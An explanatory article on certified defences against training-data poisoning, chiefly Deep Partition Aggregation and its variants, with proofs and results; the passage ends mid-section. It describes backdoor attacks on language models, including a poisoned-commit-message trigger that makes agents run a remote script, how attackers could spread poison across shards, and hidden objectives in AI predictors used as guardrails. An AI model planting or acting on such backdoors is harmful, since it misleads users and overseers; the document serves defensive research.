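# Training ensembles on disjoint data to limit the influence of any part of the data

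## Poisoned training data and what it means to bound its influence

An ensemble trained on disjoint data is a machine-learning system that provably limits how much any small part of the training data can change its output. To build one, developers split the training data into separate parts, called shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and train one model on each. Every model receives the same input, and the ensemble returns the most common answer. A corrupted example affects only the model trained on its shard, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer leads by enough votes, a handful of corrupted examples cannot overturn it. The standard version is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020 as a defence against people who tamper with training data.

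### Models, training and voting

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as an email or the opening of a sentence, and returns an output, such as the label "spam" or a probability for each possible next word. A training procedure sets the parameters using a collection of examples called the training set. Most procedures use gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes which way each parameter should move to reduce the error on that batch, and moves all the parameters slightly in that direction. Any example can affect the parameters this way, and there is no simple way to tell afterwards which example had which effect.

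Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, point out that the data for both stages may be untrustworthy and that there is too much of it to check rigorously. Developers often fine-tune several models from the same pretrained model, called the base model, so all of them start with whatever the base model has learned.

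An ensemble is a group of models, called members, that answer jointly. Engineers mostly use ensembles for accuracy, because members that err on different inputs correct one another when they vote. In an ordinary ensemble, the members' training sets may overlap heavily or even be identical, so one bad example can affect all of them. Training each member on a disjoint shard of the data removes the overlap, but each member then has less data to learn from.

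### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change the behaviour of the model that learns from it. The attacker can do this without touching the model or the computers it runs on. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that judges an email by how often its words have appeared in past spam. The attacker sends junk mail stuffed with words from legitimate correspondence. The victim correctly marks it as spam, so no label in the training set is false, but the filter learns to treat words like "invoice" and "Thursday" as evidence of spam and starts to discard real mail. An attacker who has a sample of the victim's mail can match its vocabulary, and one who doesn't can use words from a dictionary.

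A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mixed 250 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary document, up to a thousand characters, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens (words or fragments of words). The trained models wrote normal text until their input contained the trigger, and then wrote gibberish. A hundred documents were too few to produce this effect. The attack worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 percent of the smallest's.

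So the effect of the poison depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the total. A bigger collection therefore does little to dilute the poison. The guarantees for partitioned data are stated in terms of the number of poisoned examples, which is roughly the right quantity to use.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result; the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes a more harmful attack by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They hid instructions in ordinary-looking documents such as commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to changes in code. The models were to become agents that type commands into a computer, and the attack was meant to make them produce a command that runs a remote script whenever a file path contained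 the string "anthropic". With 0.1 percent of the pretraining text poisoned, the agent built on a model of 4 billion parameters produced the command for 92.7 percent of the triggering prompts, by a generous measure that counts a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts contained the command. The backdoor survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They did not think three data points were enough to say why.

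Ordinary testing is a poor way to find poisoning. In the study with the commit messages, the backdoor never activated on normal requests. Tests can also miss poison that has no trigger. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001 percent of a language model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on the standard language benchmarks did not change.

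### Influence as a comparison of two training runs

Saying that those 250 documents caused the gibberish means that the same training procedure, run without them, would have produced a model that does not write gibberish after the trigger. More generally, the influence of a subset of the data is the difference in a system's output between training with that subset and training without it. Let $f_D$ be the model that the procedure produces from a training set $D$. On an input $x$, the influence of a subset $S$ is the difference between $f_D(x)$ and $f_{D \setminus S}(x)$. If the outputs are labels, they either agree or don't, but if they are sets of probabilities, we have to choose a measure of distance.

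The starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples are also random. The comparison has to hold both fixed, because otherwise two runs could differ even on identical data, and that difference would be mistaken for the subset's influence.

Influence in this sense has little to do with how a document looks. A bland commit message may have a great deal of influence even if a page full of threats has none. The influence of a group also can't be found by adding up the influences of its members. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents where 250 would be enough to create a backdoor. Removing any single document leaves the backdoor in place, so each has practically no influence by itself, although the 500 together are the whole cause. Anyone who audits the data one example at a time will miss this, which is why the definition uses subsets.

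Measuring a subset's influence directly requires retraining the model without it. This takes a lot of compute for one subset and is infeasible for all of them, and a defender does not know which subset to leave out. A bound avoids both problems because it covers every subset up to a certain size.

### Tested defences and certificates

Most defences against poisoning are supported by experiments in which they stopped several known attacks. Sosnin and colleagues describe the result as an "arms race", in which attackers study the newest defence and work around it. For example, a filter that deletes documents ending in random tokens would have caught the 250 gibberish documents but missed a poisoned commit message that reads like any other. Testing the filter against the first attack would not have shown whether it could stop the second.

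A certificate is a proven statement that one given output stays the same under any change to the training data up to a stated size. In symbols, let $\mathcal{T}^n(D)$ be the set of all training sets that one can reach from $D$ by inserting or deleting at most $n$ examples. A certificate of size $n$ for the input $x$ states that

$$f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in \mathcal{T}^n(D).$$

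The certified radius for that input is the largest $n$ that the certificate covers. Altering an example counts as two steps, one deletion and one insertion. The certificate does not depend on the method of attack, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee also applies when the poison is already in the data. If an attacker has added 20 documents and the certified radius is 30, then the clean training set is one of the sets in $\mathcal{T}^{30}(D)$. The output is the same as the clean data would have given, and the defender doesn't need to know which 20 documents were bad. A certified radius of 30 means that any subset of at most 30 examples has zero influence on that output.

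A certificate guarantees that an attack up to a stated size won't change the system's output, but that output may still be wrong. If a filter trained on clean data would discard a wedding invitation as spam, a certificate for that message guarantees that the filter will still discard it under such an attack. A filter that labels everything "not spam" has an unlimited certified radius but is useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system both answers correctly and certifies up to a stated attack size. They also report clean accuracy, the accuracy when nobody has attacked the data.

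Other methods also give such bounds. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe random smoothing for tampered inputs, which adds random noise and averages the predictions. The version for training data trains many models on randomly altered copies of the training set, so that the noise masks a small amount of tampering. Sosnin and colleagues follow gradient descent step by step and keep, for every parameter, an interval containing each value it could reach under any permitted change to the data. They use these intervals to bound the finished model's worst behaviour. Differential privacy, a technique for protecting individual records, makes the trained model depend only weakly on any one example, and Goldblum and colleagues note that this limits what a few poisoned examples can do. Partitioning needs neither noise nor an analysis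 of what happens inside training, because its proof treats the training procedure as a black box that turns a shard into a model.

### From attackers to hidden goals

Researchers developed these guarantees to defend against attackers, but the definition doesn't require an attacker. If 30 examples cannot change an output when a hostile programmer picked them, they cannot change it when they got into the data by accident either. The guarantees may therefore be useful outside security, perhaps for containing an objective that a model acquires from part of its data. An objective here is a disposition, visible across many inputs, to choose outputs that promote some outcome. A model may have one without anyone having intended it.

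Limiting the influence of poisoned data matters most for a system that is supposed to have no objectives of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to give the probability of an answer. It would predict and explain but not act. Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action causes harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If poisoned data gave Scientist AI a hidden objective, it could let through the harmful actions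 it is meant to block.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe several ways a pure predictor could acquire a goal. For example, a theory may explain the data well and also encode a hidden directive. They think this is unlikely, partly because the system favours short theories. Each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would divide it by 1,024, and elaborate goals would take many more than ten bits. They also argue that computation used for scheming would make the predictions worse, but they say the threat needs more research.

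The first part of that reply is weaker if someone has chosen some of the data, because a longer theory can overcome its penalty for length by explaining particular documents better. If it assigns each of 250 documents a probability 3 percent higher than a shorter theory does, that is enough to make up for a penalty of a factor of 1,024. An honest theory could compete if it included the hypothesis that somebody planted the documents, but that explanation would have to be found first.

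*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives LawZero's fuller argument. It uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Their training data would record most text as a claim, in the form "this author wrote that X", and training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. They bound the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities. The first is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error, and the second is the factor by which training could raise that fraction. They argue that this product is small because a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many queries to cause serious harm, and such patterns are rare and nothing in training selects for them.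 They give the same answer to the worry that an optimizer with its own goals might arise inside the network.

The argument assumes, however, that nobody has adversarially curated the observations. It leaves aside the separate concern that someone might engineer the data collection so that the correct posterior, which the predictor is trained to match, steers towards harm. Flawless training would then make matters worse. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges this kind of dependence, calling the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". A certificate could in principle replace part of the assumption about the data with a proof, for a given prediction, that no small group of documents has distorted it.

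Splitting the data cannot guard against every objective a model might learn from it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio observes that models imitate text written by people with goals, and that the patterns in the text carry those goals. His example is self-preservation, a pervasive theme in human writing. If such a collection were split into a thousand shards, every shard would contain that theme, so all thousand members could learn it and vote accordingly. Splitting might work only against an objective that depends on particular data, and only if there is so little of that data that it reaches a minority of the members. Even then, a certificate covers one output on one input, while an objective can affect many outputs. An influence too weak to change most answers might still decide the ones where the vote is close.

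## The partition-and-vote construction and its guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to calculate a certificate for an ensemble image classifier from its members' votes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, call this method the most prominent of its kind, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends it from labels to generated text.

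### Assigning examples to shards

The method starts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any piece of data into a whole number. Let $h(t)$ be the number for a training example $t$, and let $k$ be the number of members. The example goes into shard $i$ if $h(t)$ leaves the remainder $i$ when divided by $k$:

$$P_i = \{t \in D : h(t) \equiv i \pmod k\}.$$

For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. CIFAR-10, one of their test collections, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With $k = 50$, each shard holds about 1,000 photographs, and a photograph whose pixel values add up to 300,127 goes into shard 27, because dividing that sum by 50 leaves a remainder of 27.

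The hash must depend only on an example's content, so that an inserted example joins one shard and every other example stays where it was. If a developer instead assigned examples to shards in rotation, an attacker who inserted one example at the top of the list would push every later example into the next shard and change the training data of all 50 members. Moving examples to even out the shards has the same flaw, since one insertion can set off a chain of moves.

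Gosch and colleagues show that the rule can be relaxed slightly to let the hash also use data that the developer knows is clean. They work with graphs, which are collections of items joined by links, and consider an attacker who can add or delete links but can't alter the items. The hash of a link can then depend on the two items it joins, because tampering with one link can't move another to a different partition.

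The hash doesn't have to be secret, because the guarantee already allows for the case where every poisoned image lands in a different shard. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge of the learner and the defence. With the pixel-sum rule, anyone can easily spread poisoned images across different shards, since making one pixel one step brighter moves an image to the next shard. An attacker who plants a hundred identical copies does worse, because they all land in the same shard.

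### Training and voting

Each member trains on its own shard, and training must be deterministic, so that the same shard always produces the same model. Otherwise, retraining could change the votes of members whose shards nobody had tampered with. Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples by sorting each shard by pixel values before training, and they fix the seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices.

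Each ensemble member uses its shard's index as its random seed, so the seeds all differ. The proof would also hold if all members shared one seed, but their mistakes would then be more alike. In one experiment on handwritten digits with 3,000 members, using different seeds raised the ensemble's clean accuracy from 91.6 to 93.9 percent, although the median certified radius fell from 663 to 645.

Preprocessing can also leak information between shards. The training code that Levine and Feizi adapted rescaled each image with constants calculated from the entire training set, so a single inserted image would have shifted those constants slightly for every member. Levine and Feizi instead calculated the constants separately for each shard.

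Combining the members during training would also break the separation. Federated averaging, a method for training one model across many devices, gives each device its own data but regularly averages the devices' parameters, so an example on one device soon affects all of them. Levine and Feizi, whose own method combines the members only by voting, point out that federated averaging has no comparable guarantee and that one would be hard to derive.

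To classify an input $x$, the ensemble runs all $k$ members on it and counts the votes for each label $c$:

$$n_c(x) = \text{the number of members } i \text{ with } f_i(x) = c.$$

The label with the most votes wins, even without a majority. If two labels tie for first place, the one that comes first in a fixed numerical order wins.

### The certified radius

Suppose 50 members classify a photograph, and 31 vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 7 vote "deer". The vote margin is 19. At worst, one poisoned example switches a member's vote from "cat" to "dog", which shrinks the margin by two. After nine switches the count is 22 to 21 and the answer is still "cat". A tenth switch makes the count 21 to 22 and changes the answer to "dog". The certified radius is therefore 9, half the margin rounded down.

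Ties require a small correction. If the count had been 31 to 13, nine switches would have produced a tie at 22. The radius is 9 if "cat" has the lower index and 8 if "dog" does. In general, for an input $x$ with winning label $c$, the radius is

$$r(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ equals 1 if the rival label $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

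To prove this, take two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by at most $r(x)$ insertions and deletions. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to one shard, so at most $r(x)$ shards differ between the two sets. Call the members that train on these shards the touched members. All other members have exactly the same training data in both cases and, because training is deterministic, cast the same votes. In the worst case every touched member votes for $c$ after training on $D$ and for some rival $c'$ after training on $D'$. If $n_c$ denotes the count under $D$ and $n'_c$ the count under $D'$, then for every rival

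$$n'_c(x) - n'_{c'}(x) \;\geq\; n_c(x) - n_{c'}(x) - 2r(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{1}[c' < c].$$

The second inequality is just the definition of $r(x)$. So $c$ still has at least as many votes as any other label, and strictly more than any label that would beat it in a tie. The ensemble gives the same answer. $\square$

The proof's weak point is its assumption that one example can change a member's vote to any class. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the "unit-cost assumption" and consider it pessimistic. Tampering usually changes the votes of only some of the members whose training data it affects, so an attacker will often need more examples than the radius suggests. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, get larger radii by analysing how much tampering each member can withstand.

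Altering an existing example counts as two changes because the hash may put the new version in a different shard, which changes the training data of two ensemble members. A radius of 9 covers nine insertions, or four alterations and one insertion.

The radius cannot exceed half the number of members. Even if all 50 agree, an attacker who switches 26 of them wins the vote. Certifying a label against 250 inserted documents, the number that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, would require at least 500 unanimous members. A developer can raise this limit by splitting the data into more parts, but each member then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes, so the votes become less one-sided.

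The radii in Levine and Feizi's experiments were often far below the ceiling. With 50 members on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50 percent at an attack size of nine, so the cat photograph is a fairly typical case. With 50 members on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes, certified accuracy was 50 percent at an attack size of 20. With 3,000 members on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits that is much easier to learn, that attack size was 509.

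### Disjoint shards or random subsets

Older ensemble methods train each member on a random, usually large subset of the data. Levine and Feizi cite one recommendation to use half the data per member. A poisoned example would then be in the training sets of about half the members, which would rule out any useful certificate.

Small random subsets can also work in place of disjoint shards. Levine and Feizi consider 60,000 training examples, 200 of them with falsified labels, and members that each see 50 labels. If the subsets are random and independent, an expected 15.4 percent of members see a false label. With disjoint shards, at most 16.7 percent do. Disjoint shards are therefore only slightly worse in the worst case, and their certificate is exact for the members the developer actually trained. A certificate for random subsets is about the average over all possible subsets, which the developer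 has to estimate from a limited number of members, so it has some chance of being wrong.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compare published CIFAR-10 results for disjoint shards and random methods. Against ten poisoned images, disjoint shards certified more than 46 percent of the test images with no chance of error, while the random methods certified less than 40 percent with an error rate of 0.1 percent. The threat models differed slightly, but both included inserted poison. Wang and colleagues add that errors that seem rare on a fixed test set accumulate in an online service that answers new queries indefinitely.

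### Certifying an ensemble that may already be poisoned

Levine and Feizi state their theorem for a clean training set $D$ and a poisoned one $D'$, but the proof is symmetric in the two sets. The total number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other is the same in both directions, and no step requires either set to be clean. A developer can therefore train on the suspect data and calculate the radius from the resulting votes.

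For the cat photograph, the certificate guarantees that the answer would still be "cat" if the developer deleted any set of up to nine of the 50,000 training images and trained again. If nine or fewer of the images are bad, the answer would be the same without them, and nobody has to find them to know this.

The certificate can't show that the data are clean, though. Suppose clean data would have produced the votes of 31, 12 and 7, but an attacker has planted 20 images and switched 20 members from "cat" to "dog". The developer sees 32 votes for "dog" and 11 for "cat", and calculates a radius of 10 for the wrong answer. This certificate is valid, because "dog" would still win by at least 22 to 21 after the removal of any ten planted images, but it doesn't cover the removal of all 20. To conclude that poison has not affected the answer, the developer needs some reason other than the votes to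 believe that there are no more than ten bad examples.

Each certificate also concerns a single input. An attacker who can insert nine poisoned images may be able to change the prediction for either of two photographs but not for both, because the two attacks require different members to switch their votes. Certified accuracy is nevertheless calculated as if the attacker could use the full budget against every test input separately. Wang and colleagues measured the difference for a budget of one example on CIFAR-10 with 50 members. They could certify 67.85 percent of the test images individually, while at least 68.79 percent would stay correct whichever single example the attacker inserted or deleted. They chose a small budget because the second figure requires a search over all sets of shards that the attacker might reach, and the computation needed grows quickly with the budget.

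### Sharing the unlabelled data

Sometimes an attacker can falsify labels but can't change the examples, for instance when a company collects its own photographs and pays strangers to label them. Levine and Feizi designed a variant for this case, semi-supervised Deep Partition Aggregation, or SS-DPA. Every member may use all the images, but only the labels from its own shard.

In their implementation, one neural network first learns general visual features from the whole collection without any labels. Each member then uses its own labels to fit a small classifier on these shared features. Levine and Feizi also sort all the images by pixel values and deal them out in order instead of hashing them, which is safe here because the attacker can't add, remove or alter an image. This makes the shards equal in size, whereas hashing leaves some members with less data than others. The formula for the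 radius stays the same but now counts falsified labels. A false label affects only one member because the image stays in its shard.

With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10, SS-DPA certified half the test images against 392 false labels, compared with 175 for the best earlier method. On MNIST, with 3,000 members, it certified half against 645, compared with fewer than 200 before. Most of the improvement over the general method comes from more accurate members. With 1,000 shards of CIFAR-10, each member has about 50 labelled images. Members that learned everything from those images were right 23 percent of the time, while members with the shared features were right 76 percent of the time.

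Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case, in which each member receives only one label, on the simpler task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. They used 13,007 training images and the same number of members. An algorithm first split the images into two clusters without using their labels. If a new image fell in the same cluster as a member's labelled image, the member voted for that label, and otherwise it voted for the other one. The ensemble classified 95.5 percent of the test images correctly, and every correct answer was certified to withstand up to 5,952 false labels, 45.8 percent of the total. The clustering had already separated most of the ones from the sevens, so the labels were needed only to identify which digit each cluster represented.

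These certificates don't hold if the attacker can also tamper with the images. The shared features depend on every image, so one inserted image can affect every member. Anything else the members share creates the same problem. For example, if they all start from one base model, a certificate can cover the fine-tuning data that the developer split among them, but not the data used to train the base model.

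### Overlapping shards

Finite Aggregation, a method from Wang and colleagues, gets larger radii against general poisoning by letting members share data. It divides the training set into $kd$ small shards and trains $kd$ members, where $d$ is a whole number that the developer chooses. Each shard goes to $d$ members, and each member trains on $d$ shards. A member still sees $1/k$ of the data, and a poisoned example still reaches $1/k$ of the members. With $d = 1$, the method is identical to Deep Partition Aggregation.

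Giving each shard to several members can help, even though each poisoned example then reaches more of them, because the developer knows which members share a shard and how they vote. For example, if six members cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird", one poisoned example in the original method can switch a "cat" vote to "dog" and produce a tie at two. If twelve members vote in the same proportions (six, two, two and two) and each shard goes to two members that never both vote "cat", one poisoned example can change two votes, but at most one of them comes from "cat". At worst, "cat" drops to five and "dog" rises to four, so "cat" still wins.

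The certificate generalises this count. For each shard and each rival label, it adds up how much the shard's $d$ members could narrow the winner's lead over that rival: two votes for a member that votes for the winner, one for a member that votes for a third label, and zero for a member that already votes for the rival. An attacker with $n$ examples can narrow the lead by at most the sum of the $n$ largest shard totals. If that sum is smaller than the lead, the rival cannot overtake the winner. The original proof assumes that every affected member narrows the lead by two, so the new certificate is never weaker on the same set of members.

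Compared with plain voting on disjoint shards, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest gains all required $d = 32$, and therefore 32 times as many members, which on CIFAR-10 meant training 1,600 networks instead of 50.

### A second round of voting

Plain voting discards some information. In the cat example, the 7 members that vote "deer" don't affect whether "cat" or "dog" gets more votes, even though each has calculated a score for every label. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round that uses these scores. An ordinary vote first selects the top two labels, and then every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

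If six of the seven "deer" members score "cat" above "dog", the second round ends 37 to 13. If "cat" again wins ties, an attacker who wants the answer "dog" now has to switch 13 members, up from 10.

But a run-off also gives the attacker new ways to change the prediction. The attacker can eliminate the winner in the first round by pushing two other labels above it, or replace the runner-up with a third label that does better against the winner. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a separate bound for each round, and the certificate uses the smaller one.

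On some inputs, these extra routes make the run-off weaker than plain voting. Suppose all 12 "dog" members score "deer" above "cat". An attacker who switches seven members from "cat" to "deer" changes the first-round count to 24 for "cat", 14 for "deer" and 12 for "dog". "Deer" then replaces "dog" in the second round, gains the 12 "dog" votes and wins by 26 to 24. Plain voting would still have returned "cat". The benefit of a run-off therefore depends on how the members rank the labels they did not choose, and only experiments can show whether it usually helps.

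It usually did in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments. The following table shows percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each member trains on about 1/250 of the data. The column headings give the number of inserted or deleted examples.

| Method | Members | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting, disjoint shards | 250 | 44.31 | 34.01 | 18.99 | 9.25 |
| Finite Aggregation, $d = 16$ | 4,000 | 46.52 | 37.56 | 21.99 | 11.09 |
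| Run-off, disjoint shards | 250 | 46.14 | 37.90 | 23.16 | 12.39 |
| Run-off with Finite Aggregation, $d = 16$ | 4,000 | 48.33 | 40.71 | 26.38 | 14.64 |

The run-off needs no extra training, because it only changes how votes are counted. On one graphics card, Rezaei and colleagues trained the 250 members in about 3 hours, while the 4,000 members for Finite Aggregation took 47.3 hours. The largest gain over plain voting was on MNIST, where certified accuracy against 500 changes rose from 32.42 to 37.15 percent. The run-off was sometimes slightly worse against very small attacks, because giving a vote to members that have already misclassified the input lowers clean accuracy a little.

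Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger improvement over Finite Aggregation, of up to 27.68 percentage points, from combining the run-off with an idea that an anonymous reviewer suggested. They train several networks on each shard with different seeds, average their scores, and treat the group as one member. With 50 shards of CIFAR-10 and 32 networks per shard, this combination certified 47.61 percent of test images against 20 changes, while Finite Aggregation with the same number of networks certified 19.93 percent.

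The run-off contributed very little to that result, since the averaged members reached 46.95 percent without it. Averaging may not explain all of it either. Doubling the networks per shard from 16 to 32 raised the averaged members' certified figure from 25.97 to 46.95 percent, but on the traffic signs it raised the figure only from 56.71 to 57.41 percent. The gains of three to five points are more consistent across the datasets. These results are from 2022 and 2023, for small image networks of a 2013 design.

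## Counting influence by example, by source and by amount

The certified radius is measured in examples, but training data usually come in larger units. One website may contribute thousands of pages to a language model's training text, and one contractor may supply a tenth of the labels in an image collection. A guarantee against nine bad examples is of little use against a bad source of that size. The influence a source can have depends on how many shards contain its examples and how many of those examples it takes to change a member's vote.

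### How many shards a group of examples reaches

Take a subset of $m$ examples and a hash that scatters them at random over $k$ shards. Each example misses a given shard with probability $1 - 1/k$, so all $m$ miss it with probability $(1-1/k)^m$. The expected number of touched members is therefore

$$k\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{m}\right).$$

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their backdoor. With 20 shards, these documents almost certainly reach every member, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that they left the answer unchanged. With 500 shards, they reach about 197 members, because some documents land in the same shard. If the members split between only two answers, the winner needs 448 of the 500 votes to be safe, because it would still lead by 251 to 249 if 197 members switched. The number of members reached varies from one hash to another with a standard deviation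 of about 5, so a cautious developer might plan for 213, which raises the requirement to 464 votes.

The standard certificate, which assumes the worst case, requires all 500 votes. Random placement improves on this only modestly. A unanimous vote of 500 members withstands about 346 randomly placed documents, compared with about 250 in the worst case.

The calculation also fails if someone can aim documents at particular shards. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses a hash that makes this harder than the pixel sum. The hash multiplies every pixel value by its own random weight, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after division by a prime larger than $2^{48}$. Someone who doesn't know the weights can't tell which shard an image will join. But unlike the standard guarantee, one that relies on secret weights is lost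 if they leak.

### Keeping each source in one shard

A developer can avoid the scattering by hashing the name of the source, such as a website's domain name, instead of the text. All of the source's documents then go to one shard, and the proof for partitioned data works with "source" in place of "example". In the vote of 31 to 12 to 7, the radius of 9 would cover changes to any nine websites, whether each contributed one page or a million. Rewriting a website's pages would count as one change instead of two, because the pages stay in the same shard as long as the domain name doesn't change.

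The same approach could limit each client's influence in federated averaging, where one client (a device or hospital) can affect the whole model. The developer would divide the clients into fixed groups, average only within each group and have the resulting models vote. A hostile client could then change only one vote, even by sending parameters that no data would have produced, because the proof doesn't depend on what happens inside a group.

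### Splitting by time

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) splits the data by date, because a source can change its name more easily than it can backdate what it publishes. The method, Temporal Aggregation, trains one new member each period, for example each month, on the data of the last $n$ periods, and the latest $k$ members vote. It assumes that attackers can't set the timestamps on their data, although they may choose when to publish and may delay other people's posts.

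Wang and Feizi's guarantees hold for any number of poisoned examples, provided the attacker's time is limited. They define an attack's earliness as the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration as the time from its first poisoned example to its last. An attack that began $\tau$ periods ago can affect only the latest $\tau$ members, while one that lasted $\tau$ periods can affect at most $\tau + n - 1$ members in a row.

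Because the affected members are consecutive, the certificate can be stronger than one based only on the vote count. Suppose each of 24 members trains on a different month of data, and every third member votes "sport" while the others vote "politics". "Politics" wins by 16 to 8, and switching any four of its votes to "sport" would produce a tie. But any six consecutive members include only four "politics" voters, so an attack lasting six months can't do worse than a tie, however much poison it adds.

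Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published between February 2012 and December 2017. They simulated a service that updates its classifier every month to classify the next month's headlines. A single classifier trained on the latest month classified 54.09 percent of headlines correctly. An ensemble of 24 members, each trained on one month, was only slightly less accurate. For a sizable share of the headlines, it was provably robust to attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months before, or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Longer training windows weakened the guarantee against long attacks, as the formula predicts. With $n = 12$, for example, a six-month attack reaches 17 of the 24 members.

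The method requires almost no extra training for a service that already retrains regularly, because old members stay in use. Answering a query takes more computation because 24 members have to vote, but in this test they shared one pretrained language model, RoBERTa, and differed only in a small final layer. The guarantee doesn't cover RoBERTa's own training text.

A source defeats the scheme by spreading its articles over time. An author who publishes one misleading article a month contributes only 24 articles in two years, but they enter the training data of all 24 members.

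### Copies, aliases and uneven shards

Splitting by source works only if the sources are independent. Websites copy from each other, so a press release that appears on 300 of them would count as 300 sources and reach many shards. Splitting by a hash of the text instead would keep only exact copies together, since changing a single word can put a copy in a different shard.

Removing duplicates before the split can break the proof. If the developer keeps only the earliest of several similar documents, an attacker can insert a near-copy of an honest page with a slightly earlier date. This adds a document to one shard and removes the honest page from another, so one insertion changes the data of two members. A document resembling many honest pages could change more. Removing duplicates separately within each shard avoids this problem but leaves copies in different shards.

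One actor can also pose as many sources. Wang and Feizi mention this problem for data contributed by users, where an attacker can open many accounts. On the web, an attacker doesn't need to own the sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison that attackers post through the comment forms on other people's pages. They estimate that each attempt has a 0.13 percent chance of ending up in the final training data. To get 250 poisoned documents in, an attacker would have to target about 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. If the successful comments are on 250 different websites, sharding by website is no better than sharding by document, because each comment goes into the same shard as the honest website hosting it.

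A large encyclopedia may hold more text than ten thousand blogs combined, so hashing sources by name produces some huge shards and some tiny ones, and every member still has one vote. Moving sources between shards to even out their sizes would break the proof, just as moving examples would.

Shards may also differ in content. In the HuffPost data, most categories appeared in only some of the months, and a member can't learn a category that its data lack. World news changed so quickly that training a classifier on the latest twelve months instead of the latest month lowered its accuracy on those headlines from 59.00 to 25.56 percent. For travel, the longer window raised accuracy from 52.30 to 62.26 percent. Members trained on such different data will disagree more often than members trained on random samples of the same collection. Splitting by source or time therefore probably makes the radius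 smaller, although each unit of it covers more data.

### Members that are touched but not changed

So far we have assumed that the subset changes the vote of every member it touches, which is the pessimistic assumption behind the standard certificate. A touched member counts as changed only if the subset alters its vote on the given input.

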